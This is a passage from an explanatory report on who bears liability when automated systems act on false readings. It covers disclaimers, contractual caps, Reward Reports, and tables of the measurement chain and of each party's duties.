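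A disclaimer can still defeat an outsider's claim for financial loss, because it may prevent a duty of care from arising. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a favourable reference for a client from a bank with which the agency had no contract. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement can create liability for financial loss, but the agency lost because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". American courts often reach a similar result without any disclaimer, because they limit such claims to people whom the supplier of the information meant to guide. A borrower whose tokens an automated lender sold at a false price may lose a claim against the price feed's supplier for either reason, and may never have seen the feed's terms.

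Disclaimers also change how companies split the loss. Suppose the robot's manufacturer pays the cyclist €50,000, and its contract with the feed's supplier caps claims at a year's fees, or €12,000. If the cap holds, the manufacturer bears at least €38,000 of the cost of someone else's error. That may be sensible if the manufacturer can add a camera cheaply. It is much less sensible if only the supplier could have found the fault, because the cap removes most of the supplier's financial incentive to look for it.

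### Recording who controls each measurement

All these rules work better if somebody has written down where the agent's readings come from. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for this kind of purpose. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises and why, and its developers update it for as long as the system is in use. It has six parts:

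- basic details of the system and who is developing it
- the goal, the performance measures and the ways it might fail
- the people and institutions it affects, and how they can seek recourse
- the technical design, including the measurements and the flow of data
- the tests the system has to pass
- a maintenance plan, with a review schedule, events that trigger an extra review, and a log of changes

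The proposal distinguishes three kinds of feedback. In the first, a thermostat turns the furnace on when a sensor reads cold. In the second, a thermostat that learns also adjusts that rule according to its results. In the third, which takes longer, smart thermostats may change what people regard as a comfortable home, or how much electricity a whole town uses, and those changes alter the conditions the thermostats respond to.

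In a longer paper with the same title, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain why a document written once at release is not enough. One reason is that a model can change while its interface stays the same. A deployer that buys scores from an online grader could be training its agent on a different grader from one week to the next without noticing.

Neither paper is mainly about false readings, but the part on measurements is a good place to record who controls each link in the chain. The entries for the heating controller in the invented house might look like this.

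| Link | Who controls it | Who can check it | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor thermometer | Weather service | Anyone with data from a nearby station | The service moves or repairs the station |
| Delivery of the reading | Data company | Heating firm, against the service's own archive | A change of units, rounding or update times |
| Heating meter | Energy supplier | Household, by reading the dial | A new meter |
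| Calculation of the score | Heating firm | Software company, if it receives the raw data | Any change to the formula |

By writing this out, the firm would see that it had no second outdoor temperature reading and that the household could check only one of the four links. A log of changes can also help regulators. If the FAA's specialists had had an up-to-date record when Boeing gave MCAS four times as much authority over the stabiliser, one of them might have asked again whether one sensor was enough.

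Reward Reports are voluntary, and a deployer can record only what its suppliers tell it. A company may also hesitate to write down a weakness that a court could later order it to disclose. The most careless deployers would keep such records only if the law required them or insurers asked for them.

The table sets out the main duties of each party under the rules above, and where those rules run out.

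| Party | Main duties | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | Criminal laws against fraud, market manipulation and interference with data systems | Often hard to find; may owe nothing to distant victims; unsettled when a trade or a click deceives a program |
| Owner of the instrument | Calibration and repair rules in regulated fields such as aviation | Governments may have immunity; usually no duty to unknown users who lose only money |
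| Publisher of the reading | Benchmark regulation for certain financial figures; product liability if the feed is a related service | Pure information is outside the EU directive; disclaimers and caps limit claims by customers |
| Developer | Liability without fault for injury and damage to private property; robustness rules for high-risk AI | Financial losses; errors learned from training scores that nobody kept |
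| Deployer | Its contract with users; checks on input data it controls, if the AI is high-risk | Seldom any explicit duty to compare a reading with a second source |
| User | Reasonable care, since carelessness can reduce compensation | Usually cannot see the reading, and may not know that it exists |
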